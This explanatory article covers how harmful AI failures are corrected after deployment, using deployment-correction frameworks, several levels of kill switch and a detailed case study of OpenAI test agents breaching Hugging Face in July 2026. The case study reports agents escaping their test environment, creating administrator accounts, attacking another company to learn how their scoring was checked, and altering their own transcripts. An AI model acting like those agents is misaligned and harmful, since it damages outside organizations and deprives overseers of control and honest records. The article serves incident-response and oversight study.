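# Correcting a harmful AI mistake after deployment: what it takes beyond switching the system off

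## How stopping a system differs from correcting its mistake

An off switch, or kill switch, is any mechanism that lets people rapidly stop an AI system or cut off what it needs to run. Correction is the longer process that begins when someone notices a harmful failure and ends when people have repaired both the system and the damage. When an AI system in use does harm, its operator can usually turn it off, and often should. But turning it off leaves the fault in the model and the victims no better off, and everyone who relied on the system loses it.

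Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its survey of AI incidents. Switching off the chatbot would have protected later passengers but would not have compensated this one.

Suppose an airline goes further and installs an assistant that issues refunds and changes bookings by itself. This assistant is an agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps. The model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can run it. Each running copy is an instance. On a holiday weekend, thousands of instances may run from the same weights, each dealing with a different passenger. The model's developer will also have kept checkpoints, which are versions of the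 weights saved at particular points in training, so there is usually an older version to go back to.

The airline may well use a hosted service, in which the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and the airline sends requests over the internet. The developer can then cut off the airline, or every customer at once. The airline may instead use an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and run. In that case the airline can shut down its own copy, but the developer cannot shut down any of the downloaded copies, and nobody can shut down all of them.

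### The stages of a correction

Now let the assistant go wrong. Over one weekend it pays refunds under a rule that does not exist, cancels the bookings attached to them, and writes notes in the customer files recording that the passengers agreed. A full correction would go roughly like this:

1. **Notice.** Someone sees that the odd refunds form a pattern. It might be an accountant, an automated monitor or an angry passenger at a gate.
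2. **Trace.** Staff find out what produced the refunds. The model is one suspect, but so are the airline's written instructions to it and an error in the fare database.
3. **Decide.** Someone with authority weighs the harm of carrying on against the harm of stopping, while other passengers are using the same assistant to rebook missed connections.
4. **Contain.** The airline stops the failure from spreading.
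5. **Reach all copies.** The same fault may be live in instances on a backup server, or at another airline that uses the same model.
6. **Reverse the effects.** Staff restore the canceled bookings and strike the false notes from the files.
7. **Repair the model**, or whichever other part turned out to be at fault.
8. **Return it to service**, after tests that give some reason to think the repair worked.
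9. **Compensate** the passengers who missed a flight or paid for another one.

Real cases rarely follow this order. An airline that notices it is losing money will stop the problem from spreading before it traces the cause, which is what "containment" usually means.

An off switch contains the failure by stopping the system and only those copies that its holder controls, which gives people time to trace the fault. It cannot detect a fault or act on one unless somebody has attached a monitor and a rule to it, and it does not restore a lost booking. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes the same distinction for much graver failures, in which systems have slipped out of human control. It treats containment and neutralizing the threat as separate steps, with recovery after both. In its account, a system may survive containment so long as it can no longer operate freely.

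Records of ordinary incidents also show shutdown as one response among many. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract what organizations and others reportedly did afterwards. Their scheme has separate labels for temporary shutdown, later restoration of the service, investigations, court cases and payments to victims. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 in response to an order from the Italian data protection authority, the block was labeled a restriction and the order a regulator's action. Another label, denial, covers cases in which the responsible party rejected blame, refused a remedy or left the matter unresolved. It appeared 288 times among some 24,000 labels. The counts don't reliably show how often each stage takes place, since lawsuits make news and engineering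 fixes mostly do not, and the researchers did not check whether any response worked.

### The framework of O'Brien, Ee and Williams

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out an early plan for handling such failures. It was written for companies that build the most capable models and sell access to them. O'Brien and colleagues expected testing before release to miss some problems. Some failures appear only when a model interacts with other software and hostile users. Others appear later, because users find ways to get more out of a model already on sale, for instance by wrapping it in software that turns it into an agent. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it ends. The plan was meant for catastrophic risks, such as help with designing a pathogen, but most of its measures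 would suit the airline too.

The term "deployment corrections" refers here to the restrictions a developer can impose on a model in use, which are only part of the whole process of correction. The mildest restrictions fall on users. A developer can block particular accounts or admit only approved users. It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can also filter the model's outputs, reduce the amount of text it can process at once, forbid certain uses, or remove tools such as web browsing. The most severe restriction is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market, to cutting power to the machines that host it, to destroying the model and its data. The airline would want a restriction from the middle of this range. It would disconnect the refund tool and let the assistant keep answering questions about baggage.

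There are so many settings because full shutdown is disruptive, and people put off disruptive decisions. It can break every product that customers have built on the model, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much else depended on either. They doubt that companies would be as quick to withdraw a model used in thousands of other products.

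The paper organizes these measures into a four-stage process modeled on incident response in cybersecurity. The first stage is preparation. The company works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, writes down who may order which measures, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service. A fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, staff watch the model in use and sort real incidents from false alarms. The third stage, execution, includes both containing the incident and remediation, which means fixing the root cause. If someone has used the model to design a pathogen, closing the account may contain the incident. If the design is already in circulation, containment has failed, but the company still has to change the model so that nobody can repeat the misuse, and then test whether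 the change has caused new faults. In the fourth stage, recovery and follow-up, the company decides whether the model may return at all, informs customers, considers refunds and asks why its earlier checks missed the problem.

In one invented scenario, about 15% of requests to a language model between one and two in the morning return answers unrelated to the question. An hour later it is about 30%. A user has set one instance the goal of developing a universal antiviral, and that instance has been intercepting other customers' requests and replacing them with pieces of its own problem to use their computing power. An automatic limit shuts out all but a short list of essential users once unsatisfactory responses pass 3%, but the essential users still get irrelevant answers. By five o'clock the security team concludes that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but a plan written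 in advance allows the team's leader to order a full shutdown without further authorization, and the leader does so. After the shutdown, technical tests trace the hack to the model itself. The company keeps the model off and declines to bring back an earlier model until it knows whether that one would do the same.

All of this assumes that the developer can still reach the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to maintain control over access and to use contracts to bind any partner that holds a copy of the weights. They say their restrictions are largely unenforceable for openly released models such as Llama-2, and the same is true of stolen copies. They recognize that outside researchers use open models to study risks, and they suggest looking for other arrangements that would keep part of that benefit.

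The framework is weakest on harm beyond the company and its customers. Its refunds are mainly for customers who lose the service during a restriction, and it describes best practice for users of downstream products as unclear. It has no procedure for undoing what a model has already done.

### What companies have adopted since

Companies have adopted parts of the scheme. In February 2024, Google paused one Gemini feature, the generation of images of people, after a fault came to light. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses this example to illustrate emergency response. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to share certain safety information, which they may use to improve their incident response plans. OpenAI tightened its own procedure after the July 2026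 incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), its responders must now pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage.

The work that organizations must do together has progressed more slowly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks for developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and regulators. Mengesha (2026) argues that companies underinvest in preparing for a coordinated response, and concentrate their safety policies on prevention, because each company pays for its own preparation while the benefit spreads across everyone. New duties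 to report incidents will not close the gap by themselves because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns, requiring an organization to report an incident does not give it the capacity to respond to one.

### A better switch, or better institutions?

People who work on correcting harmful AI mistakes disagree about what makes it hard. Some see correction mainly as an engineering problem and think the urgent task is to build an off switch that works. Others see it mainly as slow work by people and institutions, and consider the switch a small component that they may or may not use well.

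The engineering view has gained political support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that kill switches may need to be mandatory. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, says the question for lawmakers is whether every laboratory should have one that outsiders can check. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

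Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked four experts about AI kill switches for *Scientific American* in September 2026. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a switch built into data-center chips. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute, or the system would not operate. The authorities could then stop a misbehaving system by withholding the message, without having to get a command through to it. Yet Nitzberg also called the AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality", and he saw a difficulty in relying on people to decide when to use it, perhaps before they had all the facts.

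Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks shutting down an AI system in one place is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks doing it worldwide would be almost impossible. He adds that even where a switch is simple to build, stopping a system disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage, so operators have an incentive not to use it. Better hardware would not change that incentive, although a law might.

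Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School would replace the single switch with "an ecosystem of actions" that stop or isolate a system, or let it degrade safely, and told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making one work. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, rejects the metaphor as reductive because so many technologies depend on one another. Baker's criticism is fair to the word "switch" but applies less to the engineers, many of whom already think in terms of several mechanisms at different levels. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) take that approach in *AI Kill Switches*, but people must still decide where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns the mechanism, and how to verify that it worked. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill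 AI?*, add the question of when using it is justified, which they think lawmakers have left dangerously unclear.

On all of these views, a good off switch is useful but not sufficient. The views differ on where corrections usually fail. If the engineering view is right, the serious failures should be ones in which people knew what was happening and wanted to stop it but had no way to do so. If the institutional view is right, people should usually have been able to stop the system, and the harm should come from noticing the problem late, hesitating, or damage that remained after the stop. The answer may also vary by system. An airline can easily switch off a hosted assistant, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the other stages of correction. For a model with copies on machines that nobody has listed, the lack of a switch could be the whole problem.

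## A complete correction: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Both companies later published detailed accounts, with many events timed to the minute, so readers can follow the correction from the first alerts to the last running copy of the model. OpenAI owned the machines and had never released the model that did most of the damage, so switching it off should have been easy. But OpenAI did not learn until July 20 that its own agents were behind the intrusion, a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

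The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its products. The intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research model it never planned to release. The research model drove about 95% of the agents involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

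The incident happened in an internal test, not a public product, which limits what it can show about deployed systems. No customer relied on ExploitGym, so if OpenAI had stopped it early, it would have lost some research time but broken nobody's product. Hugging Face also had its own security staff, unlike a passenger with a canceled booking. The incident is better evidence about how an organization responds than about how often a product would behave this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later measurement in which the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold once they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

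### A repair that lasted two days

The trouble centered on a server inside OpenAI's research network that ran JFrog's Artifactory, a program from which agents could download software packages. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some had begun using the server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

An internal team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

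Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity crashed the server. Responders opened a security incident the next day at 19:50 UTC and found an unauthorized user account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the passwords and digital keys that gave the agents access. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 on July 6, about five and a half hours after the incident was opened. It no longer gave new research jobs a shared password, and it blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

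The repair seemed to hold at first, as three attempts to reach outside websites through the new server failed on July 6. Another attempt succeeded at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, just under 47 hours after the rebuild. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board on the same server.

The work of July 5 and 6 repaired the server quickly and fairly thoroughly. It also wiped the old message board, although OpenAI describes that as a side effect. But the server was only part of the fault. The research model had gone through training in the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available, and OpenAI's later analysis found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of its training runs. They were sometimes rewarded for it. The new server did not change what the model had learned, and every new instance started from the same weights.

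The responders had contained the problem without tracing it, which is normal, but OpenAI then resumed testing with the problem still untraced. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the internal team had seen it in May and the June 27 responders had identified it. OpenAI now counts weak escalation among the causes of the incident. The agents that entered Hugging Face came from test runs launched on or after July 7, so that intrusion would not have happened when it did if the tests had stayed off. The model would still have needed correcting.

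### What Hugging Face could do from outside

Hugging Face could not switch off the agents because it did not know whose they were and they were running on someone else's computers. It could only shut them out of its own systems.

Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses a language model to sort serious signals from routine ones, detected the intrusion over the weekend of July 11. TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training company that built an exercise around the incident, notes that the alert did not page the on-call team, which delayed the response. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

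Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then it had closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the machines they had taken over. It had also replaced the credentials they had touched and begun replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It had reported the incident to law enforcement, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were involved.

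Deleting what the agents had left was difficult. Some of the workloads they created could come back after staff deleted individual copies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The agents had also scattered pieces of code from hacking exercises across the company's systems, and this code closely resembled a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's continuing access. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* relays a postmortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that Hugging Face staff struggled to tell this code from a real rootkit and rebuilt any system they were unsure about. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Much of that work may have gone into machines with nothing seriously wrong with them, but staff could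 not safely assume that a suspect machine was sound.

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. It could not identify the model, which it thought might be either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. So three days after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, the agents behind it were still running and were working their way into OpenAI's own network.

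### Reading the attack logs

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to review, too many for people to read quickly, so its staff turned to AI. They first tried leading commercial models on hosted services. The work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the developers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests.

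The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The company estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company while staff were still replacing them.

This complicates the case against open-weight models. Developers can't control downloaded copies, which is a serious problem when one of them does harm, but here it meant that no developer could block the people cleaning up. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised choosing a capable model before an incident and having it ready to run in-house. A developer can also lift the filters for people it trusts, but this should be arranged before an attack. METR's reviewers ran into the same filters when they examined the incident at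 OpenAI's offices, and could use GPT-5.6 Sol properly only after OpenAI switched the filters off for them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program for cybersecurity work.

Luck and the agents' carelessness also helped the investigation. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The agents had encrypted much of their material but often left the keys behind. The company matched these logs against its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test or with CyberGym, a related test.

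That finding covers the actions the company could recover. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. The known extent of the breach grew as more evidence came in. In its first notice, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. By late August, OpenAI was reporting that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one machine. They had also downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

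### How the two investigations met

On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd behavior by accounts linked to the package server. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI and did not point to Hugging Face. That activity continued while staff investigated. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved the challenge it had been set. Three minutes later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

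The first stop therefore came a little over five and a half hours after the alert, and the shutdown happened in stages. OpenAI first halted the active runs, then worked through the research environment disabling the test, and had fully blocked new launches by July 20. It has since been developing tools to halt tests across the whole company by type of test or agent. That suggests responders in July had no single command for this, so the engineers who want better switches have a point even in this case. But the delay was short compared with the 22 days that had passed since staff looked at the June 27 alert and let the run continue.

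Those responders had to deal partly with residue, meaning things a stopped system leaves behind that can still do harm. The agents that took administrator control of the package server on July 19 came from a different research model and a separate test run. In a part of the server that anyone on the network could read, they found key material and working code left by agents in earlier runs. They could use these to make a new administrator credential whenever they needed one. Stopping the earlier runs would not have prevented this, and neither would deleting any one account, since the agents could have made another.

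The cleanup was correspondingly broad. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders:

- ended 6 workloads that the agents had created;
- disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas on the package server, that agents had used for messages;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made.

They also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had taken over, and started rebuilding the whole affected cluster, including its database and storage. They temporarily blocked all outgoing network traffic from research jobs. After the July 5 outage, OpenAI had repaired the package server and put it back. This time, OpenAI first blocked the agents' access to the server and later removed the server from their environment.

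OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face almost by accident during this cleanup. The agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, and when OpenAI's staff preserved those files, they found credentials for Hugging Face among them. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials revoked, and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own intrusion. Hugging Face added that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI then realized that the two incidents were the same incident. It announced its role on July 21.

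So the victim, Hugging Face, did part of the tracing. If it had only rebuilt its systems, OpenAI would have had the credentials but less reason to connect them with a particular attack. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the stored files as soon as they found them, they might not have made the call. When people clean up after an AI system, the material that is most dangerous to leave in place may also be the only evidence of where else the system has been.

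The correction also had to include other organizations. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and said it was notifying the services' owners. JFrog had to patch its software, which other companies also use. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the new version. OpenAI's technical report describes extensive cooperation with Hugging Face but mentions no payment toward the cost of rebuilding.

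### Stopping the model

Ending the test runs stopped the agents that were active at the time, but the research model still existed in several versions and could be started again for other work.

By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and running of the model and of models derived from it. On July 28 it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had only just identified and which had been receiving a small amount of traffic.

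OpenAI has not linked that last checkpoint to any harm. But it was found six days after staff had reported the model family shut down, even though OpenAI controlled all the machines involved. The problem was record-keeping, because OpenAI could stop the checkpoint only if it knew that it existed and where it was running. A developer whose customers or partners also hold copies would have more copies to track and less authority over them.

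OpenAI kept the weights instead of destroying them. It moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This limited the investigation, because METR's reviewers could not question the research model or rerun it under different conditions, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Rerunning a model with one thing changed is often the quickest way to find out why it did something, but investigators cannot do that with a locked-away model until someone builds a safe place to run it.

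GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, stayed on the market. OpenAI says the test had none of the protections its customers get. It also reports that one of these protections, in which a second model reviews risky actions, flagged many of the dangerous steps when it was later run on records of the incident. This is a reasonable argument for treating the product differently, although it relies on OpenAI's own tests of its own safeguards. OpenAI also paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release. By August 26, some research was slowly resuming under tighter controls, while the largest planned training run remained on hold.

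### What outsiders were allowed to examine

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side of the correction comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired, worked with OpenAI's outside lawyers and checked key findings. OpenAI included that work in its own report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, released the main independent publication on the same day as OpenAI's report.

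Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied more, for a total of around 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The reviewers also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

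They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to what happened? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

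All seven concern the agents' conduct between June 26 and July 13. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own network that followed. It also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and plans for repair. The reviewers therefore did not assess the June 27 decision to let the run continue, the July 7 restart, or whether the cleanup was complete. These are the central questions for correction, and the published answers come from the company that made the decisions.

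OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. It let the reviewers quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning and required them to paraphrase the rest. According to a statement at the front of METR's report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. On the day of publication, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

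Despite its limits, METR's review found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI had said much the same in July. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

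METR attributes the pressure to tasks that could not be done as set, combined with agents that kept trying anyway. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The cause matters for repair because better protection for answer keys might have fixed much of the problem if the agents had been after them.

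The evidence needs some caution. The reviewers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors, expect that they missed others, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also altered the record so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. METR judged these alterations to be small, obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering of this kind that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means different logs or a different set of runs. Investigators who rely on an AI system's own records to trace a failure need an independent way to check them. Hugging Face had one because it could compare the agents'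 logs with its own.

### The steps and how long they took

The exact intervals in the table come from OpenAI's timestamps, and the others come from published dates. Because the steps overlap, the sum of the intervals is not the total time taken.

| Step | Who did it | When (2026) | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review an early alert and let the test continue | OpenAI on-call staff | June 27 | 22 days before OpenAI began stopping the test |
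| Rebuild the package server after the outage | OpenAI | July 5–6 | About 5½ hours from opening the incident |
| *Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt server* | | July 8 | *About 47 hours after the rebuild* |
| Contain the intrusion | Hugging Face | By July 13 | About 2 days from detection |
| Disclose it publicly, source unknown | Hugging Face | July 16 | 3 days after containment |
| Begin stopping the test | OpenAI | July 19 | About 5½ hours from the alert |
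| Remove the agents' workloads, message areas and administrator accounts | OpenAI | July 20 | Within about a day of the alert |
| Trace the intrusion to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | July 20 | 7 days after containment |
| Disclose OpenAI's role | OpenAI | July 21 | 1 day after the link |
| Report the research model's family shut down | OpenAI | By July 23 | 3 days after the link |
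| Stop all training and running of the model and its derivatives | OpenAI | July 25 | 5 days after the link |
| Find and stop one more checkpoint | OpenAI | July 29 | 9 days after the link |
| Rebuild about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure | Hugging Face | July | No duration published |
| Review the agents' conduct independently | METR and Redwood Research | July 29–August 26 | 4 weeks, with 6 days on site |
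| Return research work to service | OpenAI | Under way on August 26 | More than 5 weeks after the link, and incomplete |

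## Off switches: where they sit and what they assume

OpenAI's responders stopped the ExploitGym runs in stages, apparently because no single command would end them all. Few large AI systems have such a command. A model runs on chips in data centers, networks connect those data centers to everything else, and an agent acts through accounts that somebody has given it. People can intervene at any of these levels. Feldgoise and colleagues classify kill switches by these levels and point out that whoever can operate a switch may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

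The table runs from the agent down to the hardware. It combines their levels with a ladder of responses that Colgan, Bradley and colleagues drew up for the United States in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026).

| Level | Who holds the switch | What it stops | What else it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The business running the agent | One task, session or agent | Legitimate work the agent was doing | Other agents running from the same weights |
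| Account or credential | Whoever issued the password or key, often another company | Actions through that account | People and programs that share the account | The agent, with any other access it has |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company hosting the model | Every instance on that service | Every product that customers built on it | Copies on machines outside the service |
| Network | Internet providers and data-center network operators | Contact between the machines and the outside | Other traffic on the same connection | The model, still computing inside |
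| Data center | The site's operator, with the power company as a last resort | Everything on the machines there | Unrelated customers' computing | Instances at other sites |
| Chip | The operator, or whoever issues the chip's permission to run | All computing on that chip | Unrelated work on the same chip | Chips outside the switch holder's control |

For an ordinary mistake, an operator usually wants the narrowest switch that works. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The airline could use a switch like this to stop its refund agent on Saturday afternoon and leave the baggage assistant running. But an operator can block only the credentials it knows about, and in July some of OpenAI's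 agents had found a way to create new ones for themselves.

A switch on the model service works quickly but can cut off more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers the order did not cover, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order. After Anthropic trained a filter against that method, the publicly released model returned worldwide on July 1.

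Unlike the other broad measures, cutting the network leaves the model running where staff can examine it. But cutting it completely is difficult. Colgan and colleagues note that blocking every path in and out of a site means reaching many private companies, and that any missed path is a problem.

Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Data centers keep backup power for outages, and in two recent events it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it.

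In their invented example, a firm licenses a model's weights, adapts them for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. The developer's contract gives it no way to stop the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and creates accounts under the firm's billing arrangement, so nobody has a full list of its credentials. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees no reason to shut it down. The owner of the building that houses the machines may know nothing about what its tenant is running.

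### Chips that run only with permission

Most off switches depend on delivering a command to stop. This works poorly for a stolen or smuggled chip, because its new owner can keep it offline, in an unknown place, and shielded from any signal. For this reason, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a keep-alive design, or dead man's switch, in which the chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Nitzberg's suggestion of a message every minute is an example of this design.

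Petrie would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Every block performs some essential part of the chip's normal work, such as addition or the routing of data, and does so only when it has permission:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and it does no work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
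3. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a license for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops again.

The random number changes every time, so an owner cannot reuse an old license. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the work they do.

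The blocks would use only a small share of a chip's transistors. Each needs about 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Running the system poses more serious problems. Anyone who steals the signing keys can license any chip, and if every copy of the keys is destroyed, the chips are permanently disabled. Petrie suggests keeping backups, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license. Requiring several signers makes theft harder, but if every party must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing.

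There is also a trade-off between speed and reliability. Petrie would make licenses last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down chips that people depend on. But a chip with a fresh three-day license can keep running for three days after the authorities decide to stop it. If chips needed a message every minute to keep running, the authorities could stop one almost at once, but every chip would also stop whenever the messages failed to arrive.

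None of these designs distinguishes harmful computing from useful computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a chip that counts how much work it has done and halts when it exceeds its allowance, whatever the work was. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a milder option, in which a chip with an expired license continues at reduced capacity. In either case, a regulator could not use the license to stop the airline's refund agent and spare a hotel's booking system on the same chip. Petrie's main concern is the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Keep-alive chips make more sense for that problem, or for a system that has escaped its operator, than for the mistakes of a product its operator can turn off.

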